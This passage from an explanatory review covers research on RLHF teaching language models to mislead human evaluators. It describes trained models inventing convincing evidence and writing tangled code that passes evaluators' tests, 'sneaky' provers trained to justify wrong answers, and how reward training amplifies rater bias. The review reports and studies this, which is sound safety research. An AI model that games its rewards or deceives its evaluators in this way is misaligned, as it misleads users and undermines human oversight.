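If about half the answers about passages were correct both before and after training, acceptance of correct answers (H) rose by about 2 points with the general reward model and fell by about 10 with the task-specific one. For programs, H barely changed. People therefore accepted more wrong answers but few or no extra correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. In most of the experiments that added an explanation, people accepted more of both. These estimates are rough. The same calculation gives a 17-point rise in acceptance of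 wrong answers with the general reward model, but the published rise is 23.5 points, perhaps because the researchers weighted the samples differently.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes on passages from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's output. The evidence for programs is the weakest, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

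Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. These models became more accurate, and acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less than it did with the approval reward. The larger increase therefore seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### What the trained models did differently

Both versions of the passage-reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model supplied quotations with billion-dollar estimates of the economic benefits, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes defended one option at the start of an answer and the other at the end. Such contradictions are one of the few signs that help people reject a wrong answer, and the trained model produced fewer of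 them.

After training, the model wrote programs with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, usually three to five, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could see where it went wrong.

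This experiment provides no direct evidence about length, although people often cite it as evidence about persuasive AI in general. Wen and colleagues analysed invented evidence, consistency and readability. They counted helper functions and measured the complexity of the code, but they did not compare word counts or step counts when analysing why the outputs misled people. If anything, the programs had fewer separate parts for a reader to check.

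### A model that could not know the answer

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Since neither the model nor the reward model could identify the right answer, training could reward little besides how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

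They then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and chain-of-thought reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the short passages don't fully explain the original result.

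The objection is strong, but it does not invalidate the human judgements. The evaluators had the passage and accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three setups and did not run a new human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors would be. A model can become more accurate and still write better defences of its wrong answers.

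Wen's team said the limited information was deliberate, because human raters often cannot check everything either. That is true of some labelling, but results from a model with no access to the relevant facts are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The experiment shows what can happen on questions that neither the model nor its judge can answer. On questions the model can learn to answer, being right may be the easier way to earn approval.

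The objections to the programming result are weaker. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, and programs could have at most 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code. If so, it made the programs harder to check, and shorter outputs are not always easier to judge.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Rewarding only correct answers can also make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

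The researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The solutions came from different stages of the model's training, and the contractors were slower and less accurate on those from later stages. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions.

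Of these training experiments, the one by Kirchner and colleagues comes closest to testing length, but as the solutions became longer, they also became more repetitive and less coherent, and the fixed time limit left readers less time for each line. The paper also reports overall accuracy rather than how often people accepted wrong solutions.

To keep solutions readable, they added a much smaller model, the verifier, and alternated between two kinds of training:

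1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, called the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones.

The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions in its next round, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training, and the model kept about half of the improvement from rewarding correctness alone.

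In OpenAI's example problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. Before training for checkability, the model's solution takes about 20 words. After five rounds of training, it takes about 70 words but has the same two multiplications, each introduced by a sentence.

The sneaky solutions also changed between rounds. An early one claims that 5 × 9 is 36, which many readers would notice. A later one calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, and everything after that follows correctly from the error. In a pilot study, people judged sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately. The pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

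Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which resembles ordinary training with a reward model. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but in the same flawed pilot, they found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions.

One successor separates solving a problem from explaining the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve maths problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the answers right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. A single model trained with a method similar to the earlier one reached 22.3%. The translations also became shorter and more structured.

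The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so it also writes explanations for the 43% of answers that are wrong. The reward discourages it from making these especially convincing to the verifier, but Kim and Lee ran no human study. Some of their translations could neatly justify wrong answers, like the post-hoc explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

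A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose raters choose a longer, wrong answer over a short, correct one 55% of the time. A model trained on those labels can end up giving the wrong answer much more often than that.

Developers first convert these choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which underlies many reward models, assumes that each answer has a score r and that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

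$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Solving for the difference gives the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high score, but they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, multiplied by a number β. The best policy under this trade-off gives each answer y the probability

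$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the original model's probability. Dividing the result for the long answer by the result for the short one shows how the odds change. With β = 0.1,

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{long})}{\pi_0(\text{short})} \times e^{0.20/0.1} \approx \frac{\pi_0(\text{long})}{\pi_0(\text{short})} \times 7.4$$

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the longer, wrong answer 88% of the time, or 7.4 times as often as the right one. The next table shows how this changes with the penalty and with how likely the original model was to give each answer.

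| KL penalty (β) | Odds of the long answer multiplied by | Long answer, starting from 50% | Long answer, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

None of these inputs is a measurement. The 55.7% from WebGPT covers all longer answers, right or wrong. The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best possible policy, which rarely happens. Kim and Lee, for example, trained their solver with a β of 0.001, at which the formula would turn our 55% preference into near certainty, but real training stops long before that point.

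The same process also amplifies good judgement. If raters chose the right answer 74% of the time, a β of 0.1 would multiply the right answer's odds by about 35,000. The effect of training therefore depends mostly on which answer the majority prefers on each kind of question. Raters could choose correctly on most questions but favour the wrong answer on a few difficult topics. A reward model that learned this difference would push the chatbot towards wrong answers on those topics.

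*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process, in which preference data skews the reward and the skewed reward makes a model more likely to agree with users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its commercial model GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Developers may be slower to catch wrong answers with good explanations, which are harder to notice than flattery.

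### Are raters like the people in advice experiments?

Most of the evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers comes from people who received advice, whereas raters usually compare two outputs. If the outputs give different answers to a factual question, the rater knows that at least one is wrong. A chatbot user who sees only one answer doesn't have this warning. A mistake can also be easier to notice beside a correct solution. Comparing outputs doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

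Developers can also train and screen raters. Wen and colleagues did both, keeping 35 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 students. They removed people who seemed to agree with the model blindly, but after the model's training, the remaining raters still accepted most of its wrong answers about passages. Screening therefore isn't enough when outputs are convincing and raters have little time. Many preference labels come from less careful raters, such as anonymous website visitors who may spend a minute on a comparison.

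Time limits should matter more for long outputs. Kirchner's contractors had 45 seconds, enough for someone reading 240 words a minute to get through 180 words. That is less than half of a typical verbose solution from Fein and colleagues' tests. A rater paid per comparison also has a reason to skim, even without a time limit.

Guidelines can tell raters to check facts before considering style, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check. Showing raters specific faults may work better. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw model-written criticisms.

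Giving raters a reference answer changes their task more than any of these measures. A rater who knows that the answer is 45 does not need to infer from the explanation whether 36 is right. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can have software check the result, so the reward does not depend on the rater's judgement. The advice experiments are most relevant where such checks are impossible, as with a medical explanation or a long research report that the rater lacks the time or knowledge to verify.

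Automatic checks also have gaps. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, software calculated the reward, but it ran only two easy tests, and the trained model's programs got better at passing the tests that people wrote. Checking only the final answer also approves solutions that reach the right result through bad reasoning and, as Kirchner and colleagues found, does not reward the model for writing explanations that people can follow.

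### Labels on individual steps

Developers can also ask raters to judge the reasoning line by line. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 maths solutions. Raters marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but did not help, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

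Someone comparing two whole solutions can skim both, but a rater who labels steps has to judge every line up to the first mistake. Such a rater should find a fault however many steps there are, as long as they recognise it and stay attentive. Attention is a problem, since Lightman and colleagues found that early in their project raters spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

Step labels can also create a bias against solutions with many steps. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a correct five-step solution has a 10% chance of having at least one step rejected (1 − 0.98⁵), and a correct twenty-step solution has a 33% chance. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, which also tends to give solutions with more steps lower scores, even when they are right.

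The raters had advantages that ordinary users lack. They had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before starting, and the researchers used later checks to remove those whose work became too poor. Raters saw the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. About 86% of the solutions they labelled ended in a wrong answer, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current reward model scored highly. The raters therefore usually knew there was a mistake and only had to find it.

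On 234 questions from recent exams, the reward model trained on these step labels picked a correct solution out of 100 for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final-answer labels and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Neither comparison shows whether people would accept fewer wrong answers, because the researchers used the reward models only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

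Since then, much of the labelling has moved from people to software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this shift towards automatic labels and formal verification tools, and warns that a model trained to judge steps can still be gamed. People still label some complex tasks. For *ToolComp* (2025), annotators marked each step of solutions that used tools such as web search, and rewrote any wrong step before the model continued.

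More often, one model labels the steps, and people, software or another model check the labels. In *StepSafe* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents' actions, GPT-5.6 proposes each label, a separate model reviews it without seeing the first model's reasoning, and software confirms that any quoted evidence exists. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of solutions that search for information. A manual check of 50 of these solutions found 84% agreement with the labels. In a further audit by a frontier model, agreement was high for steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but close to chance for reasoning steps (0.12). Labelling a reasoning step meant deciding whether it added useful new information, which is partly a matter of opinion.

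Formal proof checkers avoid that kind of disagreement, but they can reject a sound step because of the way it was translated into code. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps in mathematical proofs. An audit of 30 rejected steps in one category found that the mathematics was sound in 26, so the researchers left that category out of the training data. Even when the translation is correct, the label depends on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while the benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid.
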